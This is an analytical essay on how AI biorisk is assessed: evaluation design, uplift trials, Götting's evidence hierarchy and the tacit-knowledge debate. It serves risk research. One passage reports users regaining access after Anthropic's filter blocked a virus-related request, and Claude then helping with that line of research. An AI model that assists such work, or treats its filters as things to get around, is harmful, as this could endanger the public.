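# Evaluations and theoretical argument as evidence of AI-enabled biological risk

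## What is claimed about AI and biological weapons, and what could count as evidence?

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins released on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Attacks with them are rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the number at fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, in an interview with the magazine Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, February 2026). The deadliest in modern US history, a series of contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people.

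Since about 2023, AI developers, governments and biosecurity researchers have argued about whether AI will make biological attacks more common or worse. The worry is that few people have both the desire to commit mass murder and deep biological training, but an AI system could supply the expertise to those who have only the desire. No AI-enabled biological attack had happened when Transformer's article appeared, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it is of two kinds. A first-principles argument draws a conclusion about risk from general facts about attackers, biology and AI, without testing any model. A capability evaluation tests, on a computer, what a model can do.

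### Claims that share a name

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He added that people with expertise might do harm on a larger scale than before. Either prediction could be true without the other. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, similarly told Transformer that neither "AI bio" nor "biorisk" is "one thing".

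Discussions of AI and biological weapons combine at least three claims. One is that AI could enable a person with no laboratory training to reproduce an already known biological threat. Such novices lack both information, which a chatbot can gather and explain, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice and is hard to put into words.

Another claim is that AI might help people with some training, such as a biologist from a neighbouring field or a disgruntled postdoc, by filling the few gaps that stop them from making a biological weapon. They already know how to work in a laboratory, and they can ask more precise questions than novices and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

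Another claim is that AI could help experts design something new. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out that this covers several different achievements: predicting what a protein does, designing one that works, generating a whole genome, and building an organism with hazardous traits. Success at one does not ensure success at the next.

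"AI" also covers two different kinds of tool. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn mostly from text and answer in text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and output sequences or structures. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could make little of the results. So the chatbot is the tool that matters for a novice, to whom a design tool alone is almost no use. Trained people may benefit from both, but design tools matter more to an expert designing something new. Chan and colleagues expect language models to give specialists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than any new basic competence. Design tools can propose working proteins that look little like anything known in nature.

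The two kinds of system also call for different scrutiny. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports an argument from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that a chatbot's dangerous abilities emerge without anyone intending them, whereas the builders of a biological tool generally know from the start what it is for. The two kinds may not stay separate, though. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to run the specialist tools on a user's behalf and explain the results in plain language, which would make the tools usable by novices.

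This limits what any one finding can support. If beginners with a chatbot fail at lab work, that is weak evidence about postdocs and no evidence about design tools. If a design tool yields a working protein, that doesn't show whether a beginner could make it.

In the comments on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two people argued over whether novices or people with biology training matter more. One gave an illustrative calculation: if one person in a million is dangerous, 300 million Americans include 300 dangerous novices, while 200,000 biology PhDs include 0.2 of a dangerous PhD. The other replied that timing matters, because a model good enough to get a complete beginner through the work will have been helping people with partial training long before. Both can be right. On those illustrative numbers, a dangerous PhD would have to be 1,500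 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice for the two groups to pose an equal threat. The ratio could be that large because the novice's chance of success may be close to zero, so a study of novices alone cannot settle which group matters more.

Researchers keep such claims apart by writing down a threat model, which states who might cause harm, by what route, and which obstacle AI would remove. For example, an untrained person working alone might be ready to give up because they cannot tell why their experiments fail, until a chatbot finds the fault. An experienced team would mostly not face that obstacle, so a test of fault-finding would be mostly irrelevant to the threat they pose. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out the plans of an international group of evaluators convened by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Concordia AI. NTI wants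 any claim that risk has changed to come with a threat model that specifies the actor, the setting and the pathway to harm, and with evidence that the measured ability would weaken a bottleneck on that pathway or make the harm worse.

### What a model can do, what people can do with it, and how likely an attack is

A capability evaluation tests the model alone and measures its ability, not its willingness to help. An evaluator might describe a failed experiment, ask the model what went wrong, and compare its answer with one that specialists agreed on beforehand. Safeguard evaluations test whether a model refuses, and a model that refuses may still have the ability. A benchmark is a capability evaluation with fixed tasks marked by a computer, such as 500 multiple-choice questions that give every model a percentage score. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually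 measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and across companies.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the best alternative, usually the internet. For example, if 20 in 100 people finished a task with a search engine and 30 in 100 finished it with a chatbot, the uplift would be ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The choice of alternative matters because if the chatbot were compared with no help at all, the measured uplift would include everything people could have got from a library.

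An uplift trial measures that difference by experiment. Researchers might randomly split 200 volunteers into two equal groups, give one group a chatbot and the other only the internet, set both the same task and count how many in each group finish. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running such studies, calls the name a misnomer because some trials find that AI does not help. Some trials involve only desk work, such as writing a plan for growing cells. Others take place in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological materials, for example by growing cells in a dish.

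A model's strong performance on biology questions does not guarantee that it provides uplift. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But according to METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026), it remained unclear whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks that they could not otherwise do. The research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial to investigate this question.

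Uplift also does not settle how large the risk is. NTI writes that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." For illustration, if ten people a year try to carry out an attack and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the uplift is threefold, and the expected number of successful attacks rises from one in a thousand years to about one in 330. Whether that is a small change or an intolerable one depends on how much harm each attack would do. AI might also change how many people try, which an uplift trial does not measure. The US awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year and attacks remain very rare, so a lack of skill is clearly not the only thing preventing them. Batalis told Transformer that with so few cases on record, it is hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier at all. In cybersecurity, by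 contrast, researchers have a huge sample of successful and failed attacks to learn from.

How far a test can be trusted depends partly on its construct validity, which is how well it measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test, for example, is a good measure of whether someone knows the traffic rules but not of whether they can park. Critics usually raise this problem about benchmarks, but trials have it too. Paskov and colleagues say a trial's construct validity is threatened when its control group doesn't represent the real alternative to AI, or when its outcome measure covers only some of the routes an attacker might take.

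Tests also differ in repeatability, which is whether the same team or another one can run the test again, on the same model or a new one, and get comparable results. Evaluators can easily put the same 500 questions to a new model on the day of its release, but to repeat a trial they must find new volunteers. Even with the same questions, scores may not be comparable, because setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and NTI notes that evaluators do not always report the setting.

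### Götting's four tiers

Jasper Götting has proposed an order for all this evidence in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a SecureBio essay from around the start of June 2026 (listed that week by Turner (2026) in the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* and by the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* of 7 June). SecureBio is a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. Götting has led AI research there since 2024 and has since taken over its whole AI group, according to his predecessor Donoughe in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*.

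Theoretical arguments form the bottom tier. Besides first-principles arguments, Götting includes expert interviews, forecasting exercises, the record of past weapons attempts and analogies with fields such as coding, where AI has already proved useful. He credits these arguments with bringing him and many others into the field and with justifying spending on better evidence. But he does not think they can persuade a sceptic, or be enough on their own for a consequential decision.

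The next tier, evaluations, is very broad. It ranges from multiple-choice biology exams, through experts questioning a model over many turns, to agents working on complex tasks in a simulated research environment. Götting accepts that some of these are far better evidence than others, but he considers them all cheap, comparable and repeatable. He also thinks that in any of them, a poor result from a properly tested model is some reason to believe a danger is absent.

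He ranks well-run uplift studies in real laboratories higher, as the most convincing evidence anyone can gather before an attack. He counts only the Active Site trial as large enough to qualify.

Actual incidents and near-misses rank highest, though Götting recognizes a problem with this. Someone would still have to show that the attack would not have happened without AI, and he expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have managed it anyway and got a little extra help. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years. Incidents also lack the control group that a trial uses to estimate what would have happened without AI, so they could turn out to be less clear evidence of AI's role than the trials ranked just below them.

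Demonstrations are deliberately left out of the list. A demonstration is a single striking case, such as a transcript in which a chatbot gives an alarming answer. According to Chan and colleagues, the debate began with something similar, a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots produced worrying answers within an hour. Götting first considered placing demonstrations between arguments and evaluations. He grants that they can prove that a capability exists, but he concluded that they should rest on stronger evidence and not replace it, which makes them a way to present findings to an audience. That seems right, because one transcript doesn't show how often the model would answer so well, or whether a search engine would have done as much.

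Götting compares the middle of his ranking to drug development. A chemist may reason from mechanism that a molecule should block a disease, and a test-tube study may show that it does so in a dish, but only a clinical trial shows whether patients get better. Evaluations are like the test-tube study: they give stronger evidence than reasoning alone, and weaker but far cheaper evidence than a trial. The comparison explains well why a good score doesn't prove harm, since many molecules work in a dish but fail in patients. It fits less well when it comes to the consequences of a mistake. Götting points out that wrongly dismissing a drug does limited damage, while wrongly dismissing a biological danger could be catastrophic, so he thinks people will have to act under more uncertainty than drug regulators accept. AI developers may also replace a model before a trial of it is over, whereas a drug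 stays the same molecule throughout its development.

### What the ranking leaves open

This is one proposal, from an organisation that builds evaluations. SecureBio has developed a benchmark for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Tessa and Anemone, 2026, *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*), and SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations. It asks some companies to cover the cost of assessing their models, though its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* commits it to disclosing this and to refusing money that depends on the results. These interests don't make the ranking wrong, and Götting places his own organisation's main product below laboratory trials, so the ranking does not obviously promote it. The claim that evaluations give the best evidence for the money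 calls for more caution.

The order may not hold for every threat model. It seems natural for novices doing laboratory work, because researchers can observe them directly in a trial. The case is weaker for biological design tools, for which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended literature reviews and expert consultation over evaluations. Expert users are also a problem. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a summary of the METR post, warns that many critical threat models will need trials that are substantially harder to design and run. Götting concedes that people worried about semi-experts may dismiss even an excellent study of novices. They may learn more from a modest test of the users and obstacles that concern them than from a superb trial of others.

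The ranking also does not show whether the strongest evidence is the most useful for a decision. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies tend to measure how well people use AI for a task now, when the safety question is often how well they would do a few years after a model's release, with more practice. Götting thinks safety researchers might manage a proper laboratory trial once a year, but a company deciding whether to release a model next month cannot wait for one.

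## What can reasoning from first principles show?

The usual first-principles argument that AI makes biological attacks more likely has five premises:

- Some people want to cause mass harm.
- Lack of skill is what stops many of them from using biological weapons.
- Part of that skill is knowledge.
- AI supplies the knowledge better than search engines do.
- The obstacles that remain do not cancel the gain.

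Anyone who accepts all five should expect the danger to grow as AI improves. Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, set out an early full version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He predicted that language models would spread existing abilities to more people, while biological design tools would increase the harm that the worst possible attack could do. He called most of these risks speculative and hoped that naming them would lead others to collect evidence.

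### Who wants to cause mass harm?

Some people clearly want to use biological weapons. The Aum Shinrikyo cult and al-Qaeda both set scientists to work on them. The dispute is about how many such people there are. Amodei worries that there may be a large number. Sandbrink himself thought that very few people would want to release an engineered pandemic. Manheim told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and his answer was that most people don't want to do it. The typical American mass shooter is a man in his mid-thirties with no special training, and nobody knows whether he would use a disease instead of a gun if he could.

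New capabilities can also change motives. Sandbrink points out that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons either, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. If AI made such weapons more predictable, governments might want them more. Individuals might also make more attempts if a chatbot made the work look achievable, even if it did not improve their chances of success. Lalitha Sundaram, in an essay for the University of Cambridge's engineering biology centre, treats motive as an open question and adds that AI-generated propaganda could weaken the norm against biological weapons.

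Direct evidence of people using AI for this kind of work is new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, described five cases of researchers using Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence.

The people in all five cases were working scientists, not the lone amateur in the usual argument. Several were in state-backed research programmes, and all of them reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. They wanted help with grant applications, study designs, data analysis and computer-aided design. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them meant harm, and much of the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

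*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026), the Associated Press report on the disclosure, is only partly right to say "blocked". In one case Anthropic's automatic filter stopped a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus, but the operator of the service behind the request regained access within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same line of research. In another case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. The filter did little or nothing to stop the other three. In one of those, a recent model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating.

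These cases are good evidence that trained scientists want to use AI for research that could be turned to harm. They aren't evidence that anyone wanted to cause mass harm, and they provide little evidence about ability. A blocked request shows what somebody asked for, but not what they could have done with the answer. A finished grant application doesn't show whether the experiments would work, or whether the scientist would have written much the same thing alone. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological threat closer.

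The cases also don't show how common such activity is, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Intent is also hard to infer from a conversation. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic suspects that a user who openly says they want to do harm is probably not very sophisticated. The company understandably withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. It also had a commercial interest in how the public saw its safety work. Ortutay reported that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

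### Is it lack of skill that stops them?

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes the usual argument for this premise, which is that few people have the skill to misuse dangerous pathogens because people need long training before they are allowed to work with them. The historical record partly supports this. Aum and al-Qaeda had strong motives, but their biological weapons programs failed. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States was a veteran biological researcher for the US Army.

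The premise concerns people who already want to do harm, so the many biology PhDs who never attack anyone don't disprove it. Perhaps a lack of skill stops those who want to do harm, while most people with the skill have no wish to, as Amodei assumes in his warning.

However, something other than a lack of knowledge could be stopping motivated people. A would-be killer may choose a gun because it is simple and its effects are certain. Someone who rejected biological weapons for that reason will not change his mind just because a chatbot can explain them. Because there have been few past attempts, it is hard to tell such people from those who would have tried if they had known how.

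Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, the best-known sceptic about AI and biological weapons, accepts this premise more firmly than most of the people she disagrees with. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and she wrote the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the main barrier is expertise, since the materials and equipment have ordinary civilian uses and are fairly easy to buy. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited. She disputes that AI can supply the expertise everyone else lacked.

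### Is AI better than a search engine?

Sandbrink gave three reasons to expect language models to become more useful than search engines. A model can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it at a beginner's level, and point out problems the user didn't know to ask about. The third reason matters most for the argument, because a search engine is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to search for. Sandbrink left open whether the models of 2023 were already more useful than search engines.

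In an early exercise on attack planning, RAND (2024), the American research institute, found that the AI models' output generally mirrored information already on the internet. It concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk, but called for future tests to include more models and more researchers. Götting responds to this kind of finding in Transformer by arguing that finding scattered pieces is very different from asking one question and getting them all put together. He is right that the same facts can be more useful in one form than in another, but how much more useful has to be measured.

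Another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 about producing a live virus from synthetic material. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. RAND's 2024 study tested different models and examined whether their output added anything to what was on the internet, while Brent and McKelvey examined whether the output was correct. Both findings could be true of the same model. No beginner tried to follow the instructions in Brent and McKelvey's conversations.

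### The know-how that instructions leave out

The main objection to the argument is that the kind of knowledge a chatbot can give is the smaller part of the skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have made similar predictions about each new biotechnology since the 1980s. She thinks they keep mistaking access to instructions for skill.

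Her main example is a Soviet institute in Russia that designed two biological weapons and sent them to other facilities for production, with samples and correct, detailed protocols. The staff at those facilities were professionals with state support, but they could not make the weapons until the designers came in person. In one of the two cases, production took five years. Even after the designers had filled the gaps in their colleagues' knowledge, fitting the process to the new site took three additional years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

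She gives several reasons for such failures. Written instructions include only what their author can put into words, and skilled scientists may not be aware of everything they do. Scientists also have to adapt instructions to local equipment, supplies and even water. In the Hear This Idea interview, she describes a postdoctoral researcher from Belgium who spent about a year mastering a delicate technique in a New York laboratory, but could not repeat it after returning home. His colleagues suspected the water but never knew for certain.

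Some know-how belongs to groups rather than individuals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes communal knowledge, which a team builds by working together and tends to lose when it splits up. Organisations also hold knowledge in their habits. Secret programmes are bad at building either kind, because secrecy keeps people apart. In the interview, she adds that secret programmes promote people for loyalty over competence, and that South Africa's once had a dentist in charge of a facility.

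In reply to the idea that AI can troubleshoot for a beginner, she argues that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad. Experts can judge the advice, but they still have to test it in the lab. She also complains that most assessments stop once an agent has been made. Turning the agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and can ruin the earlier work. Sundaram similarly calls the move from the computer to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

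The replies mostly accept that tacit knowledge matters, but dispute how much of it can't be put into words. Sandbrink split tacit knowledge into types and expected AI to do little for bodily skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. But a lot of what people call tacit is just undocumented, like the small changes to a protocol that a colleague would mention if asked, and an AI could mention them too. He also expected AI to help with communal knowledge, since a model can draw on many disciplines at once.

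Sandbrink and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley use the same word for different things here. Sandbrink means knowledge that comes from combining several fields, which a model trained on a broad literature might well supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means what a particular team has learned by working together, which cannot be in any model's training data. Both kinds of knowledge exist, so they disagree partly over which kind past programmes lacked.

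Götting goes further than Sandbrink. He suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold them. His evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions on which o3 beat most experts in their own specialities. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* presents the result as surprising because success in science often depends on practical experience and hard-to-find know-how. The result is a problem for the claim that practical judgement cannot be put into a machine, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came close to making in her interview. It doesn't answer her point that beginners still have to recognise what they are seeing, describe it properly and act on the model's advice with their own hands.

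Brent and McKelvey dispute the objection by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working explosive. They use this case and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses to identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, and they argue that language models can put those elements into words. The Norwegian case refutes the broad claim that nobody can do difficult technical work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's central point is that living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals. It is also a single success, and there is little record of people who tried something similar and gave up.

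Her own evidence has a selection problem too. Most of it comes from programmes that ended by the early 1990s, before anyone could show an AI model a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. One of her examples supports both sides. During the Cold War, Western scientists disbelieved certain Soviet measurements of sapphire quality because they could not reproduce them. Then a former Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The missing information fitted into one sentence, as Sandbrink would expect, but the British still needed about a year of practice to match the results.

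Some people now think the tacit knowledge barrier is falling. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center list the replacement of once-tacit knowledge among the near-term risks of AI, and a chapter of Moulange's 80,000 Hours podcast interview is titled "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Abi Olvera still holds in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring. Sundaram takes a middle view, that people have often overlooked the barrier but that automation, standard methods and AI-assisted training may erode it. The one large laboratory trial with beginners, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant benefit from AI. This supports the sceptics, but only for those models and tasks.

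### Two readings of Aum Shinrikyo

Nearly everyone in this dispute mentions Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had money and a laboratory and wanted to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway instead, killing 14 people.

Sandbrink identifies specific mistakes that a chatbot could have corrected. Seiichi Endo, the cult's lead scientist, had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents he had chosen. ChatGPT readily explained this fact when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023. For another agent, Endo had the relevant instructions but could not make an essential step work. Sandbrink thinks Endo might have succeeded with an AI assistant that gave him tailored advice and helped him troubleshoot.

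Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the cult was far from success for many reasons. She says in the Hear This Idea interview that its members had no expertise that applied to the agents they had picked. Knowledge of one organism carries over poorly to another, so a doctorate in virology was little help with bacteria. A group that fails with one agent and switches to another has to start learning again from the beginning. The cult also had to hide from the police, which made learning harder. On her account, a chatbot would have corrected one mistake, but Endo would still have faced other problems.

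Sandbrink cites her book as the source for one of the mistakes he thinks a chatbot could have fixed, and for his similar examples from al-Qaeda and Iraq. So they mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about what would have happened if one thing had been different, and a single historical case can't settle that. Sandbrink concedes that Aum also failed for other reasons. If any one of those was enough to sink the project, it would have failed even with Endo's mistake fixed, but if the mistake was the last serious obstacle, fixing it would have let the project succeed.

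Neither account covers Aum's planning in much detail. Manheim told Transformer that in the subway attack, when the cult did have a working weapon, it had not figured out where and how to release it. Had it done so, the attack could have killed hundreds. Götting thinks this operational side of an attack gets too little attention, and today's AI is already good at some kinds of logistics. So Aum might have gained more from help with planning than with laboratory work.

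The host of the podcast suggested that Aum, Iraq and South Africa may have failed because they all ran their programmes badly, not because the task is so hard, and that the next group might be better managed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy itself leads programmes to favour loyal people and communicate poorly, whoever is in charge. That is plausible for large groups, but less so for one person with an AI system, who has no colleagues to keep secrets from. Sandbrink expected small groups to benefit for this reason if AI ever took over enough of the scientific work, though the language models he had tested could not do that.

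### Seven steps

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he remembered something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

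A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why listing the steps has this effect. Suppose a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a failure at any step ends the project. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5 to the seventh power, or about 0.8%. If AI raises the chance of success to 90% at three of the steps and doesn't change the other four, the overall chance rises to 4.6%. People who fear AI and people who dismiss it could both cite this result, because the chance is almost six times higher but still low.

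It also depends on the assumption that one failure ends the whole attempt, but real people try again. If each step allows three attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of passing a step is 87.5%, and the chance of passing all seven is 39% without AI. The same AI help raises the chance of passing all seven to 58%.

| Assumption (illustrative) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
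| One attempt at each step | 0.8% | 4.6% | 5.8 |
| Three attempts at each step | 39% | 58% | 1.5 |
| One attempt, and one step that AI does not help has a 1% chance | 0.016% | 0.09% | 5.8 |
| One attempt, but one person in ten has a 90% chance at every step and the rest about 46% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 1.5 |

The row with a 1% step tests the premise that the remaining obstacles do not cancel the gain. When the chances of passing each step are simply multiplied, the obstacles never cancel it completely, and AI still makes success 5.8 times as likely. But the chance of success stays below one in a thousand, so for practical purposes the hard step is enough to protect people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in effect claims, through histories, that several steps are like this one.

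In the last row, the average chance of success at each step is still 50%, but some people are good at every step. That alone raises the overall chance of success from 0.8% to 5.1%, a larger increase than the AI produced in the first row. Multiplying the averages doesn't account for these people, so a long list of steps can make a project look harder than it is for the few people most likely to succeed.

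The assumption of three attempts is also open to doubt. If 39% were realistic for past groups, about four out of ten serious attempts should have succeeded, and far fewer have. One explanation is that a person who doesn't know why an experiment failed will repeat the mistake, so that three attempts are worth little more than one. A failed attempt can also waste weeks or months of work. An AI that finds faults could then matter far more than the table suggests, because it would make each repeat a real new attempt. In the extreme case, it would raise someone's chance of success from 0.8% to 39%, a factor of fifty. Another explanation is that each step may have less than a 50% chance of success, in which case even real new attempts would achieve less.

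The same seven steps therefore give a factor of 1.5, 6 or 50, depending on assumptions that all sound reasonable. More argument won't narrow that range much. That would take data on how often people fail at each step, whether they can tell why, and which steps AI helps with.

### What argument is good for

Evaluators can only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and most of those are first identified through argument. In a paper only a few pages long, Sandbrink predicted that models would work with images as well as text, help with failed experiments and operate specialist tools for users. He also called for studies that compare AI with the internet. The paper required little more than reading, thought and some questions to a chatbot, and it appeared years before the first large laboratory trial.

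Argument is also almost the only way to assess threats that nobody can test. No one will run a trial in which volunteers build and release a weapon, and researchers can't enrol secret state programmes in their studies. Most evaluations concentrate on designing and producing an agent, so claims about whether AI would help with the later stages of an attack rest largely on reasoning and on cases like Aum Shinrikyo.

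The dispute over tacit knowledge has been useful in a similar way, although neither side has won. Sandbrink's types of tacit knowledge suggest different tests, since written questions can check for undocumented tips but not for bodily skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to ask which stage a technology makes easier, whether the benefit lasts into later stages, and what new problems it creates. She also wants them to watch what working scientists do with AI. In her interview, she complained that public debate jumps from zero to 100% with every new technology, when the sensible question is whether the technology helps by half a percent or by ten.

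As the seven steps show, an argument cannot answer that question about size, and it cannot settle timing either. Sandbrink expected that chatbots would probably stop making false statements as developers improved them. Yet early in 2026 Transformer reported that new models from Google and Anthropic still tended to confuse novices, although they sped up experts. Sandbrink may still be right, because he gave no date. Sceptical judgements can also go out of date. Sundaram recounts that in March 2025 the US National Academies considered existing AI tools unable to create new viruses. Moulange has since told 80,000 Hours that scientists can design small organisms that outdo anything in nature in a narrow respect.

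The categories used in theoretical arguments can become outdated. Sandbrink's distinction between language models that help novices and biological design tools that help experts shaped much of the early discussion. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents that write software could now help people modify or build their own biological tools, so a language model may affect both kinds of risk.

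The most practical weakness of reasoning from first principles is that an argument about "language models" applies equally to all of them. Only testing can show a company whether its new model is more dangerous than the last. Anthropic says, based on test results, that its models from 2025 were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say this of its current models. Reasoning can still provide a threat model, and a review co-written by Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, concludes that a confident answer about biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it.

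## What do automated capability evaluations measure?

An automated capability evaluation gives every model the same tasks and marks the answers in the same way, so evaluators can use the scores to distinguish between models. A score's implications for biological attacks are much less obvious, and depend on which tasks the evaluators chose, whom they compared the model with, and how they marked the answers.

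The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions, on which OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists in 2025.

### How an evaluation is made

Evaluators begin with a threat model and pick an obstacle the attacker would face. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says that each evaluation should measure one specific capability. Evaluators can then combine several to cover a particular kind of attack, and rearrange them if the threat changes. The obstacle behind VCT is troubleshooting, or working out why a virology experiment has gone wrong.

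Experts then write the tasks. For example, virologists wrote and checked the 322 questions in the original VCT. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. The model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones. A harmless equivalent would describe a flat loaf of bread, show a photograph of it, and list six statements about the yeast, flour and oven, two of them true.

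The answers must not be easy to look up, or the test would measure how well a model searches or remembers. SecureBio intended the VCT questions to have no answers on the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Publishing the questions would defeat that purpose, because later models could learn the answers in training. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists VCT among the private tests Meta ran, alongside tests with public questions.

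A score of 44% is hard to interpret without human scores on the same test. SecureBio gave its virologists questions from their own sub-specialities and let them use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. Such baselines take a lot of work to collect. For *ABC-Bench*, a set of tasks for AI agents, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid biologists who could program $200 for each task they finished. They allowed up to five hours per task and checked screenshots to make sure nobody used AI. The biologists spent 175 hours in total, but only 9 to 13 people did each task. Liu and colleagues suspect the biologists could have done better, because they had to write code when many biologists would normally use ready-made design software, and some lost marks through programming mistakes. Part of the models' lead therefore comes from skill in programming rather than biology.

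Next, the evaluators set the conditions under which the model works and try to draw out its full ability. Meta tried a range of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and reported the best result. On the written biology questions, its Code World Model did best without a system prompt. Meta also let every model write up to 65,536 tokens (pieces of words), so that none ran out of tokens while reasoning. It did not retrain the model to remove its safety training, as a determined attacker might, so the scores may understate the model's ability.

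Small decisions about how answers are marked can change an evaluation's result. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes instructions that showed models where to put their answer with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the marking program would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection AI had not removed it.

A model's score also depends on the scoring rule for refusals. In Reflection AI's VCT results, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the average. If a model refused half the questions and answered the rest perfectly, it would score 50% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this on one ABC-Bench task, getting a perfect score while refusing more than half of the attempts. Leaving refusals out makes more sense for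 measuring ability, but the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the ones it refuses.

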